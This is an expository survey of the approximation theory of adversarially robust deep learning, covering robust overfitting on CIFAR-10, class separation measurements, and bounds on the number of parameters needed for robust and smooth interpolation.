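# Limits of adversarially robust learning with deep networks: what approximation theory shows about network size, data quality and perturbation size

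## Robust error, adversarial training and the gap to be explained

Adversarially robust learning studies classifiers whose inputs an opponent may alter slightly. A robust classifier gives the right label for an input and for every permitted alteration of it. Deep neural networks can learn to do this almost perfectly on their training examples yet fail on about half of new examples that an opponent has altered. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training procedure, the amount and quality of the data, and the networks themselves. Approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well functions of one kind can reproduce functions of another, addresses the networks. Researchers use it to study which networks can exist, regardless of how they are trained. This includes how large a robust network must be, how much randomness in the labels it can tolerate, and how far the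 opponent may move the inputs before low error becomes impossible.

The subject grew out of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". The same images often fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth alone could not be the cause. In the standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye.

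### Networks, perturbations and errors

An input x is a list of d numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has n = 50,000 training pictures. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3072. The theory mostly treats two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The network computes a score f(x), and the sign of the score is the predicted label.

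Most of the theorems concern ReLU networks. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and replaces every negative entry by zero:

h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on, with σ(t) = max{0, t}.

The score is a weighted sum of the last layer's entries, and it is a continuous function made of flat pieces. P is the number of parameters, counting both weights and constants. On CIFAR-10 pictures, a network with a single layer of 100 units has 307,400 parameters, about six times the number of training pictures. A network with more parameters than training points is called over-parameterised, and practical image classifiers nearly always are.

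The perturbation radius δ is the largest distance by which the opponent may move an input. Most experiments measure this distance in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change in any coordinate, and some use the ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line distance. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is δ = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The robust test error of f is the probability that a new example has some wrongly labelled point within reach:

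R(f, δ) = Pr[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ has sign f(x′) ≠ y ].

Robust training error is the share of training points that have an input within δ that the network misclassifies. Setting δ = 0 gives the clean errors usually reported in machine learning. One misclassified input in the neighbourhood is enough to count as an error, so R(f, δ) never decreases as δ grows and is never below R(f, 0). The robust generalisation gap is robust test error minus robust training error. A network with zero robust training error is called a robust interpolator, and it assigns each training point's label to every input within δ of that point.

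*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing R(f, δ) exactly for a given network is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. Experimenters usually run an attack and count its successes. This gives a lower bound on the robust error, since a stronger attack might succeed more often. The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input (3 for f(x) = 3x), gives an upper bound. If f has Lipschitz constant L and |f(x)| is larger than Lδ, no permitted change can flip the sign of the score, so x is provably safe.

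### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data small. The loss ℓ is a penalty such as max{0, 1 − y·f(x)}, which vanishes once the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each point by the worst loss in its neighbourhood. On a finite training set the problem becomes

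min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(f(x′; θ), yᵢ) : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ δ }.

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. For a linear score w·x, the attack has a closed form. On a positive example, the opponent moves each coordinate by δ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by δ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Each term is tiny, but with d = 3072 the sum can be large, which is why linear classifiers are vulnerable to this attack.

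Nobody has such a formula for a deep network. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the neighbourhood, moves each coordinate a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clips any change larger than δ, and repeats. The training step then adjusts the weights as if the altered picture were the original. PGD could in principle miss a much worse point. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual pictures and found many distinct maxima with nearly the same loss. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but it does not rule out stronger attacks of other kinds. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test pictures correctly under attack.

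### What happens on CIFAR-10

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated this experiment with δ = 8/255 and a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with unusually broad layers. They trained it for 200 passes through the data and cut the size of the weight updates by a factor of ten after pass 100. Robust test error fell almost immediately to its minimum of 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training loss kept falling. They called this rise in test error robust overfitting. In ordinary training, over-parameterised networks can usually reach zero training error without harming test error.

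Clean test error barely changed over the same period, from 13.9% when robust test error was lowest to 13.4% at the end. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same curve as having almost zero robust training error, nearly 50% robust test error and slightly under 20% clean test error. That clean error is too high for this network and better fits the smaller ResNet-18 that Rice and colleagues also trained, which had 18.2% clean and 46.9% robust test error when they stopped it early.

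A separate set of runs gives all four errors side by side. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without adversarial training and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at δ = 0.031. Converted from their accuracies and gaps, the errors in per cent are:

| Training | Clean, training set | Clean, test set | Robust, training set | Robust, test set |
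|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 6.19 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.16 | 16.49 | 6.55 | 56.49 |

The ordinary network classifies clean images very well, but the attack makes it misclassify every image. Adversarial training reduces robust training error to 6.55% but leaves a robust generalisation gap of 50 percentage points. It also raises clean test error by about ten points, and many researchers assumed this increase was unavoidable.

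The same pattern appears across data sets and norms. Rice and colleagues saw robust test error rise from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet with δ = 4/255. It rose less on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 128/255, from 28.4% to 31.1%. Neither penalties on large weights nor masking or blending the training pictures did better than stopping early. Only extra unlabelled pictures combined with early stopping gave a clear improvement, to 40.2% for the smaller network. These figures are from 2020, and later training methods have lowered robust test error.

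### How far apart the classes lie

One explanation would make the failure unavoidable: perhaps pictures of different classes lie so close together that the permitted changes turn one into another. Yang and colleagues checked. For every training picture in four data sets they found the nearest training picture with a different label, by exact search in the ℓ∞ norm, and then did the same from test pictures to training pictures. The smallest distances they found were:

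| Data set | δ | Training to training | Test to training | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

The class separation, 2ε, is the smallest distance between two inputs of different classes. The last column gives the robustness ratio ρ = δ/ε, calculated from the distances between training images. When ρ is below 1, the δ-neighbourhoods of differently labelled points do not overlap, so a classifier can label every input in them correctly.

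The figure 0.212 for CIFAR-10 is the minimum distance between classes, so ε, which is half that distance, is 0.106. In their introduction, Shi and colleagues give ε = 0.212 with classes 2ε apart, which doubles the measured separation, but they later correctly quote 0.21 as the minimum distance. The comparison with 8/255 still holds, because 0.106 is more than three times as large.

If whole classes are this far apart, and not just the sampled pictures, a robust classifier exists, and Yang and colleagues wrote one down. Let D₊(x) and D₋(x) be the distances from x to the nearest positive and the nearest negative input, and take

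f(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x)) / 2ε.

At a positive input, D₊ is 0 and D₋ is at least 2ε. A perturbation of length δ changes each distance by at most δ, so afterwards D₊ ≤ δ and D₋ ≥ 2ε − δ. If δ < ε, D₋ is still larger than D₊, so the function stays positive. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/ε, about 9.4 for CIFAR-10, and wider separation allows a smaller constant.

These measurements cover only samples, so two classes of real pictures could come closer together somewhere the samples did not reach. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. They also set a few pictures aside. The SVHN figure holds after they removed three of 73,257 examples, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, and Restricted ImageNet contains three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures.

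The formula is also limited because it uses distances to the complete classes, while a learner knows only the training pictures. Separation guarantees a minimum distance from a new cat picture to the nearest dog, but it doesn't limit how far the new picture can be from the nearest cat in the training set, so copying the label of the nearest training picture may well fail. Class separation also doesn't control the sample spacing q, which is half the smallest distance between any two training inputs, whatever their classes. For example, including the same photograph twice with the same label makes q zero but does not change ε.

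### When accuracy and robustness conflict

If two inputs of different classes are at most 2δ apart, their midpoint lies within δ of both. The classifier can give the midpoint only one label, so it makes a robust error on at least one of the two inputs. Zero robust error therefore requires classes more than 2δ apart. Closer classes may also force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, depending on how they are arranged, as a one-dimensional example can show.

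Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, let δ = 0.1, and let the label be −1 to the left of ½ and +1 to the right. A threshold at ½ has no clean error but 20% robust error, because the opponent can push any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across it. No rule has lower robust error. If each x between 0.3 and 0.5 is paired with x + 0.2, the midpoint argument shows that every rule misclassifies at least one member of each pair under attack, which gives a robust error of at least 20%. Some robust error is therefore inevitable, but the threshold at ½ minimizes both clean and robust error, so this example has no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

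*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the same interval is divided into ten stripes of width 0.1 with alternating labels. The rule that labels every stripe correctly has zero clean error but 100% robust error, since a perturbation can move any input into a stripe of the other class. The rule that always answers +1 has 50% clean error and 50% robust error, and pairing off neighbouring stripes shows that no rule has a lower robust error. Accuracy and robustness do conflict here, because no rule minimises both errors.

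The conflict disappears if the gaps between neighbouring stripes are wider than 0.2. Each point in a gap then takes the label of the nearer stripe, and the accurate rule has zero error of both kinds. Yang and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier example by Tsipras and colleagues, which had suggested that robustness and accuracy are inherently at odds. In that example, the classes have bell-shaped distributions with unbounded tails, so they overlap, and the result holds only for perturbations at least as large as the distance between the distributions' centres. Standard image benchmarks, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.66, are far from that case.

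### Splitting the excess error

Labels may also be random, which is called label noise. If an input has the label +1 with probability 0.9, even the best possible rule is wrong on that input one time in ten. The Bayes classifier b always picks the more probable label. The confidence margin ζ is a lower bound on how far the probability of a label is from one half; in the example, any ζ below 0.4 works. When labels are noisy, the class of an input means its more probable label, and class separation means separation between these classes.

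Since even b makes mistakes, the theorems bound the excess of a network's robust error over the lowest possible one. Let g be the classifier with the lowest robust error. Perturbation can only add mistakes, and b has the lowest clean error of all, so

R(g, δ) ≥ R(g, 0) ≥ R(b, 0).

Subtract R(b, 0) in place of R(g, δ), then add and take away R(f, 0). This gives the inequality that Shi and colleagues use throughout:

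R(f, δ) − R(g, δ) ≤ [R(f, 0) − R(b, 0)] + [R(f, δ) − R(f, 0)].

The first bracket is the clean excess error. The second is the loss that perturbation causes, which Zhang and colleagues show is exactly the probability that f labels an input correctly but has its decision boundary within δ of that input. If the classes lie more than 2δ apart, perturbation causes no loss for b, so b is also a best robust classifier and the inequality becomes an equality.

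On the CIFAR-10 curve, the network's robust test error was 43.2% at its lowest, made up of 13.9 points of clean error and 29.3 points of perturbation loss. By the end of training, clean error had fallen slightly to 13.4 points, but perturbation loss had risen to 38.0. The robust overfitting therefore came entirely from correctly classified pictures that had ended up too close to a boundary.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of the gap to be explained. Yang and colleagues' ordinary network had 6.19% clean test error, so the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 is almost certainly no higher. If the separation measured in the samples holds for the classes as a whole, some classifier has at most about 6% robust error. The fully trained network's robust error is about 45 percentage points higher.

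### The part that approximation theory can settle

Those 45 points can come from three sources. Approximation error arises if networks of the chosen size cannot come close to the best robust classifier. Estimation error arises because the training set is finite, so the network that fits it best may not be the best on new data. Optimisation error is the remaining difference, between the network that training produces and the one that fits the training set best. Early stopping shows that optimisation error can be negative, since the network with 43.2% robust test error fitted its training data worse than the one with 51.4%.

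Approximation theory addresses the first part and some of the second. An over-parameterised class may contain many robust interpolators that all fit the training set perfectly but differ greatly elsewhere, and one can ask whether any of them has low robust test error. A proof that no network with P parameters achieves this applies to every training method, whereas a proof that a good network exists, such as the one by Shi and colleagues, leaves open whether any training method would find it.

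Such proofs rely on measures of complexity. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "positive to the right of t", the VC dimension is 1, since no such rule makes the left of two points positive and the right one negative. A class with a small VC dimension cannot produce enough different labellings to handle every arrangement of data, and lower bounds on network size follow from this. Smoothness, written α, is roughly the number of bounded derivatives of the function that the network has to approximate, and a network needs fewer parameters to approximate a smoother function. In the Hölder sense, |x| has α = 1 because of its corner, while x·|x| has α = 2.

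Two groups have drawn opposite conclusions from the same separation measurements. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in robust accuracy on test data to the training methods. Their evidence comes from adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues. In one CIFAR-10 setting, this reduced the robust generalisation gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points and robust test error from 51.4% to 47.7%. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) reply that even if a robust function exists, networks of practical size may be unable to represent it, because the required size grows exponentially with d in the worst case. They conjecture that this limit, rather than a flaw in the algorithms, explains the drop.

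Rice and colleagues' experiments on width fit neither view neatly. Doubling the width of their network helped a little, lowering the final robust test error from 51.4% to 48.8% and the best from 43.2% to 41.8%. Robust overfitting persisted at every width they tried.

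## How many parameters it takes to fit the training set robustly

About √n parameters are enough for a network to fit n training points if it doesn't have to be robust. For CIFAR-10, that is one parameter for every 224 pictures. A robust interpolator must also label the ball of radius δ around each point correctly, which usually takes more parameters. How many more depends mainly on the robustness ratio ρ = δ/ε.

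Distances are in the ℓ2 norm except where ℓ∞ appears. "Of order X" means X times a constant, and in upper bounds possibly also times powers of logarithms. All the bounds are for the worst case. An upper bound holds for every data set of n points in d dimensions, while a lower bound is proved using data sets that are particularly hard to fit robustly. None of the bounds restricts what the network does far from the training points, so they don't determine robust test error.

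### Fitting the points alone

Researchers call fitting a training set memorisation, and their first constructions used about n parameters for n training points. According to *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025), Park and colleagues reduced this to n^(2/3) in 2021. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir reached √n, up to logarithmic factors, in the same year, with layers only 12 units wide.

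In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) reuse Vardi and colleagues' network and describe its parts. The network projects every input onto a line and divides the line into about √n intervals, each containing about √n of the n training points. For each interval, a small block of units outputs one long number, and later layers read the points' labels from its binary digits. With n = 50,000 and two classes, the network uses about 224 of these numbers, each with about 224 binary digits, one per label.

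Such long numbers are unrealistic, since standard software stores a weight in 32 bits. At that precision, P weights have 2^(32P) possible settings. A network that can fit every two-class labelling of 50,000 examples needs a different setting for each of the 2^50,000 labellings, so it must have at least 1,563 parameters.

A network needs at least about √n parameters, even with unlimited precision. If networks with P parameters can fit every labelling of some n points, their VC dimension is at least n. Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995 that this dimension is at most of order P², so P must be at least of order √n. The first layer also needs connections to all d inputs, which adds a term of order d. For CIFAR-10, √n + d is about 3,300.

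### Why a ball costs more than a point

The projection onto a line can fail once each point becomes a ball. A random projection from d dimensions to m typically multiplies the distance between two points by about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of a ball unchanged. Projecting CIFAR-10 pictures onto a line therefore brings them about 55 times closer together, so balls of different classes can overlap. No later layer can separate two inputs that the projection maps to the same point.

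Egosi and colleagues turned this into a limit on narrow networks. For any width k below d, there is a data set of n points that no network of that width, however deep, can fit robustly once ρ exceeds 4832 · n^(−2/k). The largest ρ that networks of a fixed width can guarantee for every data set of n points therefore falls towards zero as n grows, including for the 12-unit layers of Vardi and colleagues. However, the constant is so large that the theorem rules nothing out for data sets of ordinary size. At width 12, the threshold drops below 1, the largest meaningful value of ρ, only when n exceeds 10²².

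They also proved that a width of order log n is enough for balls with ρ up to order 1/√d. A width of k suffices for every data set when

ρ ≤ n^(−2/(k−6)) / (4√(e·d)), where e ≈ 2.718.

For CIFAR-10's n and d, 28 units per layer allow ρ up to about 0.001. Once the width reaches d + 6, networks that robustly fit the training set exist for every ρ below 1, with a depth of order n·d·log(d/(1 − ρ)). The outputs of these networks may change arbitrarily steeply between the balls, so fitting with a small Lipschitz constant is a different and harder task.

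### Bounds that do not follow ρ

Earlier work gave a single parameter bound for a wide range of ρ. Li and colleagues showed that, for data in the unit ball and ρ below ½ in either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm, a network with on the order of nd parameters can reach zero robust training error. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. Yu, Gao and Zhang proved in 2024 that a network with on the order of nd² parameters, by Kim and colleagues' count, is enough for every ρ below 1.

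Li and colleagues derived a lower bound of order √(nd) parameters, where √(nd) is about 12,400 for CIFAR-10. They state the theorem without a range for ρ, but it cannot hold for every ρ, because Kim and colleagues constructed networks for very small balls with on the order of √n + d parameters. This is far fewer than √(nd) when, for example, d = √n.

Kim and colleagues then followed the number of parameters across the whole range of ρ. Only the ratio matters, not δ or ε separately. If every input is c times as large, dividing the first-layer weights by c gives a network that fits the enlarged data with a radius of cδ, using the same number of parameters. Their lower bound has two terms:

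P is at least of order (ρ²·min(n, d) + 1)·d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d)·√n.

The term with the factor d comes from the width of the first layer, and the term with the factor √n comes from VC dimension.

### The width of the first layer

The width argument needs only d + 1 data points. The origin has label −1, and the points e₁, …, e_d have label +1, where e_j has a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. Each e_j is at distance 1 from the origin, so ε = ½ and δ = ρ/2.

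Let W be the weight matrix of the first layer, with m rows, one for each unit. If Wx = Wx′, the later layers receive the same values for both inputs, so the network gives both the same label. This must not happen when x lies within δ of some e_j and x′ lies within δ of the origin. The differences x − x′ fill a ball of radius 2δ = ρ around e_j. So the null space of W, the set of all vectors v with Wv = 0, must be at least ρ away from every e_j.

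If m is small, the null space is too large for that. Its dimension is at least d − m. The squared lengths of the projections of the d vectors e_j onto a subspace of it with dimension d − m add up to d − m, so at least one squared length is (d − m)/d or more. Each e_j has length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem that e_j lies within √(m/d) of the null space. Hence ρ ≤ √(m/d), which means m ≥ ρ²d.

In three dimensions, a single unit with weights (1, 1, −1) has the plane x₁ + x₂ = x₃ as its null space, and each e_j is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 from that plane. With any other weights, at least one e_j is no farther than this from the null space. One unit is therefore too few for any ρ above 0.58.

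If there are fewer than d + 1 training points, the same proof works with n − 1 of the e_j. If there are more, putting the extra points at 2e₁, 3e₁ and so on, all labelled +1, doesn't change the argument. In general, the first layer needs at least ρ²·min(n − 1, d) units, however deep the network is. Each unit has d + 1 parameters, which gives the width term of the lower bound.

### Pairs of balls and VC dimension

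The VC argument uses the fact that a robust fit to two points also determines the labels of other inputs inside their balls. For any labelling of e₁, …, e_k, let c be the vector whose jth coordinate is +1 if e_j is labelled positive and −1 if it is labelled negative, with zeros after coordinate k. The two training points are c, labelled positive, and −c, labelled negative.

These two points are 2√k apart, so ε = √k. A positive e_j matches c in coordinate j and differs from it by 1 in the other k − 1 coordinates, so its distance from c is √(k − 1). The negative ones are equally far from −c. If δ is at least √(k − 1), or equivalently ρ² ≥ 1 − 1/k, a robust interpolator for the two training points must give all k inputs the chosen labels.

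With n/2 such pairs, placed far from one another, the same networks can label nk/2 inputs in every possible way, so their VC dimension is at least nk/2. It is also at most of order P², so P must be at least of order √(nk). The largest possible k for a given ρ is about 1/(1 − ρ²), capped at d.

The bound reaches its maximum at ρ = √(1 − 1/d), where it becomes the √(nd) of Li and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 this ρ is 0.9998, so Kim and colleagues' proof supports √(nd) only when the balls of different classes almost touch. This hardly matters for image data, because the width term is larger unless n exceeds about d², which is more than nine million training examples for images of CIFAR-10's size.

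### Networks for small, moderate and large balls

Kim and colleagues proved the upper bounds by building a different network for each of three ranges of ρ. Within a range, one architecture works for every data set of the given size, and only the weights change. The parameter counts leave out a term of order d for the input connections.

| Range of ρ | Order of parameters that suffices | Quality of fit | Upper end for CIFAR-10's n and d |
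|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | Exact | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | n·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) | Wrong on an arbitrarily small part of a ball | 0.0036 |
| From there to 1 | n·d²·ρ⁴ | Exact | 1 |

The network for the smallest balls works in four steps:

1. The first layer projects the inputs onto m dimensions, with m of order log n, and rescales them. Training points of different classes are then at least √m apart, and the ball around each point has a radius of at most 1/(4n).
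2. The next layer shifts the points so that every coordinate of every training point is at least 1/(3n) away from the nearest whole number. This is always possible. The fractional parts of n numbers leave a gap of at least 1/n somewhere, if one treats 0 and 1 as the same place, and the shift moves the whole numbers to the middle of that gap.
3. The whole numbers divide the space into unit cubes, and each ball now lies inside a single cube. Two points in the same cube are less than √m apart, so no cube contains balls of both classes. The network rounds each coordinate down to a whole number and combines the results into one integer that identifies the cube.
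4. The network of Vardi and colleagues then gives each of these integers its label, with about √n parameters.

Rounding down jumps at whole numbers, but a ReLU network's output is continuous, so the network rounds wrongly in thin strips next to them. In this range, the strips can be thin enough that no ball touches them. Training points of the same class may share a cube, so their balls may overlap, and the spacing between those points does not matter.

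Larger balls no longer fit into a gap of width 1/n. For the middle range, Kim and colleagues split the training set into groups of about 1/(5ρ√d) points and give each group its own shift and subnetwork. With CIFAR-10's n and d and ρ = 10⁻⁵, this makes 139 groups of about 360 pictures. Each subnetwork needs about √360 ≈ 19 parameters, so together they need about 2,600, compared with 224 for the smallest balls. A subnetwork outputs the correct class number for points in its own group and ideally either 0 or the correct class number for points in other groups. The final output is the largest of the subnetworks' outputs.

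A shift that works for one group of balls can leave balls in other groups overlapping the strips where rounding gives the wrong result. Kim and colleagues measure the error as the share of a ball's volume that is mislabeled, and they can make this share as small as they like. But this does not guarantee a small robust training error, because a network that mislabels only a millionth of each ball still has a robust training error of 100%.

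Units that jump from 0 to 1 would remove the strips and give an exact fit with the same number of parameters. Egosi and colleagues' network uses only ReLU units and fits exactly for ρ up to order 1/√d. Kim and colleagues put its size at order n + d.

For the largest balls, m must grow. Projection to m dimensions can shrink the separation between classes by a factor of about √(m/d), so the balls stay apart only if m is at least of order ρ²d. Kim and colleagues take m = 9ρ²d, if this is large enough for the projection theorem, and the robustness ratio after projection is then at most 5/6. They then apply the construction of Yu and colleagues to the projected data. This requires on the order of nm² parameters, or n·d²·ρ⁴. When ρ is ⅓ or more, they apply that construction without projecting the data.

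### A worked example at ρ = 0.1

This example uses n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.1. The value of ρ is only illustrative, because Yang and colleagues measured separations in the ℓ∞ norm.

Ignoring constants, the width term is (0.01 × 3,072 + 1) × 3,072 ≈ 97,400 and the VC term is about 225, so the lower bound is close to 10⁵, or about two parameters per training picture. The upper bound is 50,000 × 3,072² × 0.1⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁷, or more than 900 per picture. Before Kim and colleagues' work, the best upper bound in this range was n·d³·ρ⁶, about 1.4 × 10⁹. Robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors, only when ρ is at most about 7 × 10⁻⁸, less than a millionth of the ρ in this example.

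The lower figure is more reliable than the upper one because the width proof has no hidden constant. Because ρ²d is 30.7, some data set of this size needs at least 31 first-layer units, which have 31 × 3,073 = 95,263 parameters. The upper figure leaves out factors that greatly increase it. Projecting to 9ρ²d ≈ 277 dimensions would raise nm² to about 4 × 10⁹. The projection theorem also requires at least 600·ln n ≈ 6,500 dimensions, more than a CIFAR-10 picture has. For data of this size, the proof therefore drops the projection and uses Yu and colleagues' network at full dimension, with on the order of nd² ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ parameters.

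The theorem of Egosi and colleagues does give explicit constants. A width of about 1,400 is enough for ρ = 0.1 at these values of n and d, according to a sharper version that they draw from its proof. The minimum width for the worst data set of this size therefore lies between 31 and about 1,400. CIFAR-10 may need less width than the worst data set.

### Where a gap remains

For ρ up to 1/(5n√d), the upper and lower bounds agree apart from logarithmic factors, and a robust fit needs as many parameters as an ordinary one. Above that value, the bounds differ. For large balls and n greater than d, the upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of about nρ², which is 500 in the example and approaches n as ρ nears 1.

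When n exceeds d, the networks constructed for large balls have width of order ρ²d, which matches the lower bound on width. The bounds on the number of parameters still differ because these networks have on the order of n layers, each with about (ρ²d)² weights, while the lower bound derived from width includes only the weights in the first layer. A proof that robust fitting needs many wide layers would raise the lower bound, and a construction in which most layers are narrow would reduce the upper bound.

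Kim and colleagues explain that their VC argument can't close the gap because each pair of balls forces the network to label at most d extra inputs. The n/2 pairs therefore give at most nd/2 extra inputs, so the bound never exceeds order √(nd). They leave open how many parameters are needed.

### Counting only nonzero weights

Kim and colleagues count every entry of every weight matrix, including zeros, while Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights, which can completely change a comparison of network sizes. For CIFAR-10's n and d at ρ = 0.4, n·d²·ρ⁴ is about 1.2 × 10¹⁰, and Li and colleagues' nd is 1.5 × 10⁸. But Li and colleagues' construction has a width of order nd, and a full matrix between two layers that wide would have (nd)² entries, so the smaller number does not mean a smaller network by the usual count, which includes zeros.

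The width term of the lower bound also depends on counting all parameters, including zeros. A first layer with m units has md matrix entries, but most of them could be zero. On the data set used in the width proof, W needs at least one nonzero entry for each coordinate, since otherwise the first layer would map some e_j and the origin to the same point. This guarantees only d nonzero weights, rather than ρ²d². For small and moderate balls, Kim and colleagues' upper bounds have the same order whether or not zeros are counted. They also report that, when only nonzero parameters are counted, robustness still requires no extra parameters for very small ρ and requires more as ρ grows.

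### Width in the ℓ∞ norm

In the ℓ∞ norm, the required width jumps at ρ = ½. Up to that point it is ρ²·min(n − 1, d), as before. Kim and colleagues show that above ½ the first layer needs the full min(n − 1, d) units. Yu and colleagues had proved that a width of d is necessary when ρ is at least 0.8 and n exceeds d.

The data set consisting of the origin and the e_j shows why. If m is less than d, the null space of W contains a nonzero vector v. We can scale v so that its largest coordinate in absolute value, say coordinate j, equals ½. Then e_j − v has ½ in coordinate j and at most ½ in absolute value elsewhere, so v lies within ½ of e_j in the ℓ∞ norm. But the null space must be at least ρ away from every e_j, which is impossible if ρ is greater than ½.

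The class separations that Yang and colleagues measured fall on both sides of this jump. CIFAR-10 has ρ = 0.29, so a network that can robustly fit every data set of that size and separation needs at least 259 first-layer units. For SVHN, which has images of the same format but ρ = 0.66, the network needs at least 3,072. If every connection has its own weight, the first layer alone then has at least 9.4 million parameters.

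Convolutional networks can reach this width with far fewer parameters because they reuse the same weights at every position in the picture. A first layer with 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels computes 16,384 values from a 32 × 32 colour picture using only 448 parameters. The width bound still applies to such a layer, but the parameter count that Kim and colleagues derive from it does not.

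## Why a smooth fit needs more parameters

A robust interpolator may still be arbitrarily steep away from the training points. A smooth fit (one with a small Lipschitz constant) can need far more parameters. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that fitting noisy labels on n training points in d dimensions with a Lipschitz constant of order one takes at least on the order of nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, this is on the order of 3,072 parameters per training image.

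They call this result the universal law of robustness. Distances are in the ℓ2 norm unless stated otherwise, and are scaled so that the typical distance between two inputs is of order one.

### The trade-off between size and smoothness

The law measures error by the average of (f(x) − y)². The noise level v is the average variance of the label given the input, and no function has an expected squared error below v. If the more probable label always has probability 0.9, then v = 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. A network with a training error of v − γ, for some γ above zero, has therefore fitted some of the noise. With high probability over the training set, every such network has a Lipschitz constant L of at least order

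(γ/√v) · √(nd/P).

A network that fits every label exactly has γ = v, so the first factor is √v, or 0.6 in the example.

Without that factor, the formula gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of √(1.536 × 10⁸ / 307,400) ≈ 22 for the network with one layer of 100 units from the first section. For a network with 100 times as many parameters, about 31 million, the bound is 2.2. If f(x) is +1 or −1 at a training point and f has Lipschitz constant L, the predicted label cannot change within a distance of 1/L. The law therefore limits this guaranteed distance to about 0.045 for the small network and 0.45 for the large one, and doubling it takes four times as many parameters.

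A simple construction shows that the law cannot be improved much. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart if n grows only polynomially with d. The construction centers a bump of height yᵢ on each training point, falling linearly to zero at distance ½. The bumps don't overlap, so their sum fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of 2. Describing this function takes n(d + 1) numbers, because each point has d coordinates and a label.

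One can save parameters by first projecting the inputs onto P/n dimensions. This shrinks distances to about √(P/(nd)) of their original length, so the bumps must be steeper by a factor of √(nd/P), which matches the law. The projection works for P between roughly n and nd.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on the fact that smooth functions of many variables are nearly constant. A distribution satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L obeys

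Pr[ |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·exp(−d·t² / (2cL²)) for every t ≥ 0,

where E f is the mean of f. On the unit sphere, for example, the first coordinate is a function with Lipschitz constant 1 that ranges from −1 to 1. Its typical size is only 1/√d, or 0.018 for d = 3,072. Suitably scaled Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on cubes also satisfy isoperimetry, as do certain curved surfaces of lower dimension.

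Suppose first that the labels are random, with 25,000 equal to +1 and 25,000 equal to −1, and fix a function f before drawing the inputs. The mean of f is at least 1 away from at least one of the two labels, and f outputs that label with probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). For d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 10, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. To fit the training set, f must output that label at all 25,000 points that have it, which has probability at most about e^(−367,000).

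By the union bound, the probability that at least one of N functions fits the data is at most N times the bound for a single function. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless ln N is at least about 367,000. A network with P 32-bit weights can represent at most 2^(32P) functions, so ln N is at most about 22P and the network needs at least about 16,500 parameters. This is about ten times the 1,563 parameters needed to fit the labels at the same precision without any smoothness requirement. For L = 2, the network needs about 430,000 parameters.

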